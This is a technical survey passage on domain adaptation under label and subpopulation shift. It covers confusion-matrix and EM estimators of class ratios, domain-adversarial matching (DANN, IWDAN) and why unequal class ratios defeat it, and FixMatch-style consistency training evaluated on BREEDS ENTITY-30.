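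Their second algorithm is for online label shift, where examples arrive one at a time and the class ratio keeps changing. The simplest approach is to apply one of the estimators above to a window of the most recent examples. Lipton and colleagues pointed out that a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more likely to be out of date. According to Hu and Barria, Wu and colleagues made the first direct attempt at the online problem in 2021, adjusting the classifier slightly after each new example. Bai and colleagues followed with an unbiased estimate of the current error and theoretical guarantees. Baby and colleagues (2023) then reduced the task to online regression, which tracks a moving average, and proved that their method's extra loss, compared with a method given the true ratio at every step, grows as slowly as possible.

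The online version of Hu and Barria replaces the average over the whole sample with a running average, so the computation per update depends on the number of classes, not the amount of data. It reduced the error by up to 12%, compared with 40% for the version that uses all the data at once. In their analysis, the same dilemma appears as a trade-off between how fast the estimate converges and how precise it becomes.

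### When estimation breaks

Estimates of the new class ratio become unreliable when the confusion matrix C is nearly singular. The two-class formula divides any error in the share called positive by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the running example that difference is 0.654, so errors grow by a factor of about 1.5. For a weak classifier that calls 55% of positives and 45% of negatives positive, the difference is 0.10 and errors grow tenfold. When the smallest singular value of C falls below a threshold, Lipton and colleagues set every weight to 1, which means no correction. If C is singular because the classifier never predicts a rare class, a soft confusion matrix may still be invertible. Another option is to merge the classes that the classifier confuses, which loses their separate frequencies but preserves the estimates for the other classes.

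Small target samples make the estimated class ratio imprecise. With 100 target examples, the share of positive predictions in the running example has a standard error of 5.0 points, and the estimated class ratio has a standard error of 7.6 points. With 10,000 examples, the error in the class ratio falls to 0.8 points. For the weak classifier, it is about 50 points with 100 examples and 5 points with 10,000. The formula can also give impossible estimates. If by chance the classifier called only 20% of a small sample positive, the estimated positive share would be −9%. The resulting negative weight would reward the network in training for getting that class wrong, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. EM always produces proportions between 0 and 1. Saerens and colleagues found that cutting the target sample from 1,000 examples to 100 barely affected their estimates, but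 they had only two classes.

**A class absent from the source.** If a disease never occurs in the training data, computing its w would mean dividing by zero, and the classifier has no output for it. Both families of estimator divide the new patients among the known diseases, in proportions that still add up to 100%. Nothing in the estimated ratio or the corrected probabilities shows that a disease is missing.

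The confusion-matrix formula can give the wrong class ratio if p(x|y) changes. Suppose that in the running example the class ratio stays at 2:1, but the mean of the positives falls from +1 to +0.5, which makes them harder to recognise. The classifier now finds only 80.1% of them and labels 62.0% of the data positive. The formula still uses the old rate of 91.1%, so it treats the drop as a change in the class ratio and gives an estimate of 55.5% positives instead of the true 66.7%. The error can't be detected from the equations, because there are as many unknowns as equations and so there is always a solution.

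More detailed comparisons can. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated w and testing whether their features then match those of the target data. If a difference larger than sampling error remains, something other than the class ratio has changed. The check is useful because correction under a false assumption can make matters worse. In the error bound of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, the term for changes in p(x|y) is twice as large with full weighting as with none. (It is an upper limit, and the actual harm may be smaller.)

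*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* extends the reweighting approach to within-class shift, which is one way p(x|y) can change. The method treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes that only the subclass proportions change. It estimates those proportions from unlabelled data and corrects the classifier's outputs without retraining. This would work in a winter when viral pneumonia displaces bacterial pneumonia, provided that the model has found the two subclasses and each still looks the same. It would not help if a new X-ray machine changed how both look.

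## From 2016: matching feature distributions, and why unequal class ratios defeat it

Reweighting assumes that each class looks the same in both domains. It can't help much when a network learns digits from computer-generated pictures and then has to read photographs of house numbers, because every class looks different. Distribution matching addresses this problem by training the network so that its features, the list of numbers z it uses to classify an input, have the same overall distribution in the source and target domains. The hope is that a classifier fitted to the labelled source features will then also work on the target features.

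*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presented the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which became the standard version. The full account appeared in a journal in 2016.

### How DANN works

A DANN has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into features, and a label predictor assigns a class from them. A domain classifier uses the same features to guess whether the image came from the source or the target. That guess needs no class labels, so unlabelled target images can take part in training. The training objective is

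E = label loss on source images − λ × domain loss on source and target images

Training adjusts the feature extractor and label predictor to lower E, and the domain classifier to raise it. The domain classifier therefore gets better at telling the domains apart, while the feature extractor changes to make this harder. If training succeeds, the features still separate the source classes but no longer reveal the domain. λ sets how much source accuracy the network gives up for similarity between domains. Ganin and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early in training.

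Implementing this takes one unusual component, a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −1. The reversed gradient changes the features in the direction that increases the domain classifier's loss.

DANN worked well on some large changes in appearance. With about 500,000 generated digit images as the source and photographs of house numbers as the target, it closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained only on the source and one trained on labelled photographs. On Amazon product reviews, it beat the same network without adaptation on nine of twelve pairs of product categories, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points. None of these tests deliberately changed the class ratio.

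### The term that the error bound leaves uncontrolled

DANN came out of a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it reads

target error ≤ source error + d + β

Here d measures how well a classifier can use the features to tell the two domains apart. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a trained domain classifier. This estimate is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The last term, β, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier can reach with these features.

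DANN reduces the first two terms but does not control β, which nobody can measure without target labels. β changes throughout training because the feature extractor does. If the features were fixed, β would be constant and ignoring it would do no harm. Ganin and colleagues note that the target error can be low only if β is low. But making d small makes β large when the class ratios differ.

### A floor under the total error

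The proof for two classes needs only counting. Let p be the true share of positives in a domain and q the share that the classifier calls positive. False positives raise q above p and false negatives lower it, so

q − p = share of false positives − share of false negatives

The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least as large as the gap between q and p.

Now suppose the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. The classifier sees only the features, so it calls the same share q of each domain positive. With the familiar ratios of 2:1 in the source and 1:2 in the target,

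source error ≥ |q − 2/3| and target error ≥ |q − 1/3|

The two gaps add up to at least 1/3 for any q. In general, source error plus target error is at least the difference between the two shares of positives. The label loss counts only source mistakes, so training pushes q towards 2/3, and all of the error then falls on the target domain. A network that makes no mistakes on the source gets at most 67% of the target right.

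Under pure label shift the result is worse. Let P(z) and N(z) be the feature distributions of positives and negatives, which are then the same in both domains. The source features have the distribution 2/3 P + 1/3 N and the target features 1/3 P + 2/3 N. The difference is 1/3 (P − N), which is zero only if P and N are identical. With two classes, exact matching therefore removes every trace of the class from the features. A classifier that calls a share q positive then makes a total error of

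[2/3 (1 − q) + 1/3 q] + [1/3 (1 − q) + 2/3 q] = 1

For the two well-separated normal curves with means of +3 and −3, the source-only classifier had a total error of 0.29% over both domains. Exact matching would raise that to 100%, and reweighting afterwards couldn't reduce this error because the confusion matrix would be singular. The lower figure of 1/3 can be reached only if the classes look different in the two domains, so that the feature extractor can, for example, move half of the target negatives onto the source positives and leave the rest where they are.

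### When the match is only partial

In practice, training doesn't match the feature distributions exactly, because the label loss works against it. The counting argument still applies. If the probability of any set of features differs between the domains by at most t, then the shares of images classified as positive also differ by at most t, and the floor falls to 1/3 − t. To classify both domains perfectly, the features must therefore keep a difference of at least 1/3. A domain classifier given only the class could label every positive "source" and every negative "target", and with equal numbers of images from each domain it would be right two thirds of the time. DANN's domain loss therefore penalises features for revealing the class.

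Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between class ratios − distance between features)²

This holds whenever the class ratios are at least as far apart as the features. It also holds if each domain has its own feature extractor, an arrangement that some earlier methods used. (The counting argument covers that case too, since it uses only the distribution of the features that reach the classifier.)

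The theorem made the conflict widely known, but its lower bound on error is weak. If the class ratio is 2:1 in the source and 1:2 in the target, and the features match exactly, the theorem requires a total error of at least 0.04, while the counting argument requires at least 0.33. Whenever the features match exactly, the theorem's bound is at most half the counting bound. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest.

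They also trained DANN on three digit collections: MNIST, USPS (digits scanned from post) and SVHN (house numbers). In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly, within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. Closer matching would produce this pattern if it destroys class information, but the evidence is only suggestive. The natural class ratios of MNIST and USPS are so similar that the minimum total error the theorem implies for the pair is below 1%, and other side effects of training for too long could produce the same curve.

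### Tests with altered class ratios and altered subtypes

*Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the failure with images of vehicles and people. The source has 50% of each, while the target has 70% vehicles. If a network matches the feature distributions across domains and classifies the source perfectly, it labels half of the target images as vehicles, so its target accuracy is at most 80%.

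Their second example concerns within-class shift. The source vehicles are 50% cars and 50% motorcycles, while the target vehicles are 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. The share of vehicles needn't change, so the counting argument gives a minimum error of zero, but matching can still cause errors. Suppose vehicles are half of each domain. Motorcycles then make up 25% of the source and 45% of the target, so an exact match has to pair the surplus motorcycles, 20% of the target images, with something other than source motorcycles. If they are matched to source cars, they are still classified as vehicles. But they could instead be matched to people, and an equal number of people to cars. The overall distributions would match just as well, but 40% of the target images would be misclassified. Li and colleagues expect such errors when the subtypes of a class differ more from each other than from another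 class. Unlike a changed class ratio, within-class shift doesn't make errors unavoidable under an exact match.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on DomainNet, which contains the same object classes in six styles, including clip art, sketches, paintings and photographs. For the class-ratio test, they resampled the target so that a few classes were common and many were rare. For the within-class test, they merged similar classes into larger ones and made the mix of subtypes inside each merged class equally lopsided. They left the source unchanged. The table gives average target accuracy over six pairs of styles.

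| Method | Changed class ratio | Changed subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source-only | 45.4% | 56.0% |
| DAN | 40.2% | 51.1% |
| DANN | 43.9% | 55.1% |
| CDAN | 45.6% | 52.4% |
| Relaxed matching | 46.1% | 54.2% |
| InstaPBM | 53.2% | 63.3% |

DAN matches averages of the features instead of using a domain classifier. CDAN is a variant of DANN whose domain classifier receives the features combined with the network's class predictions, which encourages matching class by class. In 2019, Yifan Wu, Lipton and others proposed relaxed matching, which lets the density of target features exceed that of source features by a factor of up to 1 + β (a different β from the one in the error bound). If a class's share doubles, as the negatives' share does in the running example, β must be at least 1. Li and colleagues object that a large β permits many matches, including wrong ones.

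When the class ratio changed, the four methods that match overall distributions did 1.5 to 5.2 points worse than no adaptation, while CDAN and relaxed matching did about as well as no adaptation. When the subtypes changed, all eight matching methods in the comparison lost accuracy, including those that had done acceptably when class ratios changed, so success on one kind of subpopulation shift again didn't carry over to the other.

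Each of these tests changes both the class proportions and the style, and Li and colleagues report no DomainNet results with the proportions unchanged, so the tables don't show how much of the loss comes from the proportions. Matching can still improve accuracy. On VisDA2017, where the source is computer-generated objects and the target is photographs, DANN raised accuracy from 49.4% to 57.4% at the usual class ratios.

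Li and colleagues' method, InstaPBM, trains the network on several tasks instead of matching feature distributions. These include making confident and varied predictions on target images, and giving the same answer for an image and an altered copy of it. On the class-ratio test, training for confident and varied predictions alone raised accuracy from 45.4% to 52.9%, and training for consistency alone raised it to 50.9%.

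### Matching within each class

If the trouble is that overall distributions ought to differ when class ratios differ, one remedy is to match the features of each class separately. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the required condition generalised label shift:

p_S(z|y) = p_T(z|y) for every class y

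This is ordinary label shift with the features z in place of the raw input x. A class can look different in the two domains as long as its features have the same distribution in both. For example, 7s in MNIST and USPS differ in their pixels, but a suitable outline of each could be nearly identical. Generalised label shift therefore covers some cases of relaxed label shift. Unlike an exact match of the overall feature distributions, it also allows a perfect classifier whatever the class ratios in the two domains.

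The condition limits how much accuracy a change in class ratio can cost. If it holds, the source and target error rates differ by at most

Σ_y |p_S(y) − p_T(y)| × the highest error rate on any source class

If the class ratio is 2:1 in the source and 1:2 in the target, the absolute differences between the class proportions sum to 2/3. If a network misclassifies at most 5% of each source class, its target error is therefore within 3.3 percentage points of its source error under the bound.

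Nobody can match the classes one by one without target labels. But generalised label shift has a consequence that doesn't involve them:

p_T(z) = Σ_y w(y) × p_S(z, y)

The estimators in the previous section solve this same matching equation for the class weights w, with the features held fixed. Here training also changes the features, until the target's feature distribution matches that of the weighted source. In the running example, the weighted source has the same 1:2 class ratio as the target, so the floor of 1/3 disappears.

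Tachet des Combes and colleagues built this into DANN and named the result IWDAN, for importance-weighted domain adversarial network. Training goes as follows:

1. Set every weight w(y) to 1.
2. Train for one pass through the data as in DANN, but multiply each source image's domain loss by the weight of its class. Scale the label loss so that all classes count equally.
3. During the pass, record the average predictions for each source class and for the target as a whole.
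4. Find the non-negative weights that best satisfy Cw = μ, the confusion-matrix equation, and that keep the weighted source proportions adding up to 1.
5. Set w to the average of the new and old weights, and return to step 2.

The change adds negligible computation, since step 4 solves only a small problem with one unknown per class. It also works for other matching methods. It turns CDAN into IWCDAN, and it turns JAN, a method that compares features from several layers without a domain classifier, into IWJAN. Yan and colleagues had already weighted classes in 2017, but they took the weights from pseudo-labels, the network's own predictions on target images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues question whether such weights are accurate even in simple settings, whereas the confusion-matrix estimate converges to the true weights if generalised label shift holds.

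### Gains grow with the size of the mismatch

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested IWDAN on 100 tasks made from MNIST and USPS. For each task, they kept a random fraction, between 10% and 100%, of each digit in one of the two domains. They measured the mismatch in class ratios by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance in Zhao and colleagues' theorem. The divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.095; for comparison, the reversal from 2:1 to 1:2 has a divergence of 0.057. IWDAN beat DANN on all 100 tasks, by an average of 6.55%, and its advantage grew with the divergence. IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94 tasks, by an average of 2.25%.

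They also used four standard image collections, first unaltered and then after discarding 70% of the source images in the first half of the classes, but leaving the target unchanged. Office-31 and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects in several styles. The last column shows IWDAN's results with the true weights.

| Data | Divergence | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN, true weights |
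| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, original | 0.007 | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, reduced source | 0.028–0.065 | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA, original | 0.026 | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, reduced source | 0.068 | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31, original | 0.010–0.021 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Office-31, reduced source | 0.046–0.071 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
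| Office-Home, original | 0.016–0.045 | 56.4% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| Office-Home, reduced source | 0.053–0.089 | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

IWDAN improves on DANN by 1 to 3 points at the original class ratios and by 6 to 9 with the reduced source. On the digits, VisDA and Office-31, DANN loses 7 to 10 points when the source is reduced, while the network without adaptation loses about 2 at most, so the missing images explain little of DANN's decline there. On Office-Home, the unadapted network loses 5.1 points and DANN loses 7.8, so matching may account for only a small part of DANN's decline. On Office-31 and Office-Home, the larger mismatch in class ratios removes nearly all of DANN's advantage over no adaptation.

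DANN never scores below the unadapted network here, although it did in the tests of Li and colleagues. The scoring may be one reason. Tachet des Combes and colleagues report each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training, because DANN's accuracy fell as training went on. A practitioner without target labels couldn't tell when accuracy peaked, so every figure in the table is optimistic, probably DANN's most of all.

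The errors on individual digits are the ones the counting argument predicts. In one task, the source was USPS with most examples of the digits 0 to 4 removed, and the target was MNIST, where all ten digits are about equally common. A matched network has to map the target's surplus low digits onto high digits, and DANN mapped them onto ones that look similar. It classified 26% of the 3s as 5s, 18% of the 4s as 9s and 16% of the 1s as 8s, but classified more than 91% of every digit from 5 to 9 correctly. IWDAN raised accuracy on the 1s from 71% to 98% and on the 3s from 63% to 88%.

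Nearly all of the benefit comes from weighting the domain loss. On the reduced digits, with the true weights, weighting only the label loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the domain loss raised it to 94.4%. The small effect of weighting the label loss fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that class weights on a deep network's training loss lose their influence as training continues. The weights in the domain loss instead change the distribution that the features have to match.

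### Weights that confirm themselves

IWDAN's estimated weights can be wrong because the confusion-matrix equation is valid only if generalised label shift already holds, which it doesn't early in training. In the digit task above, IWDAN estimated a weight of 1.96 for the 3s, but the true weight was 2.24.

A wrong estimate can also become permanent. Suppose the network makes no errors on the source, and training has matched the target features exactly to a source weighted by some incorrect w. The predicted class proportions in the target then equal the weighted source proportions, so solving Cw = μ returns the same incorrect w. In plain DANN, all the weights are 1. If its matching succeeds, the estimated weights approach 1 even if the class ratio has changed, so applying a class-ratio estimator to a fully trained DANN is pointless. In IWDAN, the estimates have to improve before the matching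 settles. They did improve in the experiments, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why.

### Matched features with the wrong labels

Correct weights remove the minimum error that unequal class ratios impose, but they don't guarantee that the features of each target class will match those of the same source class. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which everything appears to succeed but every target prediction is wrong. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. Each domain is half positive, and the rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies both perfectly.

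Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match exactly. But the source positives lie above 1/2 and the target positives below it. Any classifier is right about a given feature value in one domain and wrong in the other, so its source and target errors always sum to 1, and a perfect source classifier gets every target example wrong. In the earlier bound, β has gone from 0 to 1. IWDAN's weights don't help, because the class ratio is the same in both domains and the correct weights are all 1.

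Li and colleagues generalise the example. If the source and target inputs don't overlap, as is usual for images in different styles, then for any wrong assignment of target examples to classes, some feature extractor matches the distributions perfectly and produces that assignment. Johansson and colleagues had also concluded in 2019 that invariant features aren't enough, and traced part of the problem to information the feature extractor discards.

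Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted matching produces generalised label shift if the features fall into separate clusters, each containing only one class and the same class in both domains. This is close to assuming the answer, since such clusters already determine the correct label of every target example. Invariance is also not necessary for adaptation. Ganin and colleagues observed that an older method, which learns features by reconstructing inputs from corrupted copies, made the domains of the Amazon reviews easier to tell apart than they were in the raw data, but still improved classification in the target domain. Adaptation depends on whether target examples end up near source examples of their own class, which can't be determined from the overall feature distributions.

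## From 2021: spreading labels to new subpopulations through unlabelled images

Distribution matching does not guarantee that target examples end up near source examples of their own class. Cai and colleagues explicitly assumed that they do, and proved that under this assumption a classifier can extend the source labels to subtypes that have no labels. They train the classifier to give an image and altered copies of it the same label. If a labelled poodle and an unlabelled Labrador look alike after cropping and recolouring, the label "dog" spreads from the poodle to the Labrador, and then to other images that resemble the Labrador in the same way.

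Cai and colleagues call this label propagation, which is also the name of an older algorithm that builds a graph with a node for every example, links similar examples and passes labels along the links until they stop changing. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, describe the idea behind this family of methods as giving an unlabelled example the label of a sufficiently similar labelled one. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) presents a recent related method, which labels examples from their nearest neighbours in the features of a pretrained network, adds them to the labelled set and repeats. Cai and colleagues train an ordinary network with consistency regularisation, without building a graph, and use neighbours only in their proof.

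### Paired components and expansion

The theory divides the source and target domains into matching pairs of components, with S_i in the source and T_i in the target. All examples in a pair belong to one class, and different pairs don't overlap. A class can have many pairs. In one pair within the class "dog", for example, S_i could be poodles eating dog food and T_i Labradors eating meat. Training the classifier doesn't require knowing the pairs.

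Four numbers describe how favourable the situation is:

- γ is the margin of the teacher, a classifier that supplies the label information from the source. In every source component, the teacher must choose the correct class more often than any particular wrong class, by at least γ. With two classes, a teacher that is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8. It can be wrong about every target example.
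- r limits growth. No component's share of the target can be more than r times its share of the source.
- μ is the consistency error of the true labels. Pool the two domains half and half, and consider every alteration that the training may apply to an image. At most a share μ of the images can have an alteration that belongs to a different class. (This μ is unrelated to the one in the confusion-matrix equation.)
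- c is the expansion factor. Two examples in a pair are neighbours if some alteration of one is also an alteration of the other. Any set that makes up at most half of a pair must, together with its neighbours, be at least c times as large as the set alone, or fill the whole pair. c must be greater than 1.

Expansion ensures that no part of a pair is cut off from the rest. The source component is half of its pair, so with c = 1.5 it and its neighbours must cover at least 75% of the pair. At least half of the target component must therefore be neighbours of source examples, and with c = 2 all of it must be.

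Stronger alterations raise c by creating more neighbours, but they also raise μ by producing more images whose class is unclear. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) notes that crops keeping only 8% of an image, such as a patch of fur, can make classes harder to tell apart.

The expansion condition comes from *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020). They required each class as a whole to expand, which is harder to satisfy when a class consists of separate breeds. Their error bound also depended on the teacher's accuracy on the target. Cai and colleagues need expansion only within each pair and don't require the teacher to be at all accurate on the target.

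### The bound

The final classifier, or student, is the one that agrees most often with the teacher on source data, chosen from all classifiers whose own consistency error is at most μ. Cai and colleagues prove that

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

Earlier work by Wei and colleagues gives c = 1.5 for a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which makes the first factor 2.5/0.5 = 5. With γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 5 × 8 × 0.001/0.8 = 5% for r = 1 and 10% for r = 2. With μ = 0.01 and r = 2, it reaches 100% and is uninformative. Larger values of c lower the bound only up to c = 2, where the first factor reaches its minimum of 3.

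The value of r reflects both changes in the class ratio and shifts within a class. If the ratio of positives to negatives goes from 1:2 to 2:1 and the mix within each class stays fixed, the share of every positive component doubles and that of every negative one halves, so r = 2. In Li and colleagues' example of a shift within a class, motorcycles go from 50% to 90% of vehicles, which gives r = 1.8 if the share of vehicles stays the same. If vehicles also go from a third of the images to two thirds, r is 3.6.

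The theorem therefore covers both meanings of subpopulation shift and relaxed label shift, since the two halves of a pair can look different as long as the expansion condition holds. Unequal class ratios put a floor on the error of exact distribution matching, but there is no such floor here, because consistency requires neighbours to have the same label without requiring the classifier to call the same share of each domain positive. With r = 2, the bound still goes to zero as μ does.

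However, r is a worst case over all components. If one rare subtype grows from 0.1% of the source to 5% of the target, r is 50 and, with the other values given above, the bound is 250%, although mistakes on that subtype can add at most 5 percentage points to the target error rate. A changed class ratio can also alter μ and c, because both are measured on the pooled data in the proof. For instance, μ rises if the class that grows has more borderline images. The bound is only an upper limit, so a student's error won't necessarily double when r does.

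### Three steps of the proof

The proof first shows that the student gives nearly every pair a single label, then shows that this label is usually right, and finally converts source shares into target shares. The numbers below use c = 1.5, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.001.

1. Call an example stable if the student gives all its alterations the same label. At most 0.1% of the pooled data are unstable. Two stable neighbours must have the same label, because they share an alteration. In each pair, find the most common label among the stable examples, and call everything with another label the minority. Cai and colleagues show that the stable part of the minority can always be split into two groups, neither of which fills more than half of any pair and neither of which shares a label with the other within a pair. Expansion gives each group new neighbours amounting to at least half its size. These neighbours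 must all be unstable, since a stable one would have the same label and already belong to the group. So each group is at most 0.2% of the data, and the whole minority, including unstable examples, is at most 0.5%. In general this limit is C = max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × μ.

2. The true labels meet the consistency requirement, so a classifier that gives them was among the candidates. It disagrees with the teacher on the source exactly as often as the teacher is wrong. The student disagrees with the teacher least, so it can't disagree more often than that. Now take the source components where the student's disagreement exceeds the teacher's error rate by more than γ/2. The student has to make up for this excess elsewhere, but it can only do so through minority examples, because the teacher's margin means that no single label fits the teacher's answers better than the correct one. These components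 therefore contain at most 4C/γ = 2.5% of the source data.

3. Count all the target examples in those pairs as errors. Their share can have grown by a factor of r, so they contribute at most 2.5% × r. In the other pairs, if the most common label is correct, the only errors are minority examples. If it is wrong, the student would disagree with the teacher too much unless the minority made up at least γ/2 of the source component, and there aren't enough minority examples for this to happen often. These pairs contribute at most another 2.5% × r. The total is 8rC/γ, or 5% × r.

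Only the last step uses r. The proof also shows why a mediocre teacher can be enough. The teacher only has to indicate which label is correct for a component as a whole, and the consistency requirement extends that label to the individual examples. With γ = 0.2, the bound for r = 1 rises from 5% to 20%, but it still goes to zero as μ does.

Cai and colleagues also extend the theorem to a third, unlabelled data set that covers both domains. The source and target don't have to be neighbours, as long as the third data set connects them. For finite samples, they bound a deep network's error by adding terms that shrink as the data grow. The number of examples required doesn't increase exponentially with the dimension of the input.

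### FixMatch

The theorem assumes that someone has found the best student, but doesn't say how to train it. For their experiments, Cai and colleagues adapted FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, designed for semi-supervised learning, where the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same population. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. Sohn and colleagues used 64 and 448.
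2. Make a weakly altered copy of each labelled image by flipping it at random and shifting it by up to 12.5%. Compute the usual classification loss on these copies.
3. Make a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image, and let the network predict its class probabilities.
4. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, take that class as the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the image in this step.
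5. Make a strongly altered copy of each remaining image, using randomly chosen distortions and blanking out part of it. Compute the loss for predicting the pseudo-label from this copy.
6. Update the network to reduce the labelled loss plus λ times the unlabelled loss.

The weak copy supplies the label because it is easy to recognise, and training on the strong copy teaches the network to give that label to less similar images. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95 confidence, so the network learns mostly from the labelled images. As it becomes more confident, it learns from more of the unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 88.6% accuracy with four labelled images per class and 94.9% with 25.

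FixMatch differs from the theorem's procedure in two ways that matter for the target domain. The theorem limits the share of examples with *any* inconsistent alteration, whereas FixMatch samples one strong alteration at a time and adds a penalty. The theorem's student never trains on target labels, whether true or predicted, but FixMatch trains on its own target predictions. A confident mistake can therefore reinforce itself, a problem that *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) and others call confirmation bias.

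### How BREEDS builds ENTITY-30

The test data came from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of benchmarks in which the target contains only subtypes absent from the source. Santurkar and colleagues made them by grouping the classes of ImageNet into superclasses, which became the classes of the new task. They started from WordNet, an existing hierarchy of word meanings, but had to edit it by hand because it groups some things by function. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" in WordNet, for example, although they look nothing alike. Santurkar and colleagues then divided each superclass's ImageNet classes at random between source and target.

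ENTITY-30 has 30 superclasses with eight subtypes each, four in the source and four in the target. In the published version, the source insects are lacewings, flies, grasshoppers and sulphur butterflies, and the target insects are long-horned beetles, leafhoppers, dung beetles and admirals. The source and target differ more in some superclasses, such as fruit, where the source has strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the target has buckeyes, acorns and two ImageNet classes called "corn" and "ear".

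People cope well with new subpopulations. Santurkar and colleagues showed annotators source images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to assign new images to one or the other. On ENTITY-30, the annotators' accuracy on source and target images differed by no more than the margin of error. Networks did better than the annotators on source images in this two-way task but worse on target images. On the full tasks, the networks' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Replacing the last layer with one trained on labelled target images recovered only part of the loss, so the features are partly responsible.

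### The result on ENTITY-30

Cai and colleagues generated their own random version of ENTITY-30, with 157,487 labelled source images and 150,341 unlabelled target images. They compared FixMatch with a classifier trained only on the source images, DANN, and MDD, a later method that also matches feature distributions. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
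| --- | --- | --- |
| Source-only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch beat the source-only classifier by 15.9 points and MDD by 8.7. DANN's results had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, compared with about half a point or less for the other three. The comparison was slightly uneven because Cai and colleagues tried three values of λ for FixMatch and trained it for 30 epochs after the 30 that produced the source-only classifier, whereas they ran DANN and MDD with default settings for 30 epochs.

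Cai and colleagues conclude that consistency training is preferable to distribution matching under subpopulation shift. That conclusion holds for one of the term's two meanings, within-class shift, which is what the experiment tested. Every superclass has the same number of subtypes in each domain, and every subtype has about the same number of images, so each superclass makes up roughly a thirtieth of both the source and the target. If each source subtype is paired with a target subtype, r is about 1, so the theorem's term for a changed class ratio had almost no effect.

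The experiment doesn't measure c or μ either. No plausible crop or colour change turns an image of a fly into one of a dung beetle, so the expansion condition would probably fail on raw images. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the theory to the features of a pretrained network, where they expect subtypes of a superclass to lie close together. If the subtypes don't lie close together, the guarantee doesn't apply.

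Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned MDD models with FixMatch on Office-31 and Office-Home. Average accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home. These gains are small, and they provide little evidence of how FixMatch performs when the class ratio changes, because the experiments did not vary it.

### Features that had already seen the target images

All four models started from the features of SwAV, a network trained without labels. SwAV is a contrastive method, meaning it gives altered copies of one image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Cai and colleagues used the published version, which was trained on the whole ImageNet training set, including the target images of ENTITY-30. The "source-only" classifier in the table had therefore already learned from the target images, though not from their labels, through a kind of consistency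 training.

Shen and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the images used to pretrain SwAV before fine-tuning it with source labels. Pretraining on source images alone gave 52.3% target accuracy on ENTITY-30, about the same as no pretraining with the same image alterations (52.5%). Accuracy was 60.3% with only target images, 62.0% with both domains, and 65.9% with all of ImageNet. Nearly all the benefit of pretraining therefore came from images beyond the source.

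Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, separated the two ingredients. They trained networks from scratch and ran SwAV on the source and target images only. Their target accuracies on ENTITY-30 were:

| Pretraining | Source labels only | With FixMatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| SwAV, source and target images | 66.0% | 72.0% |

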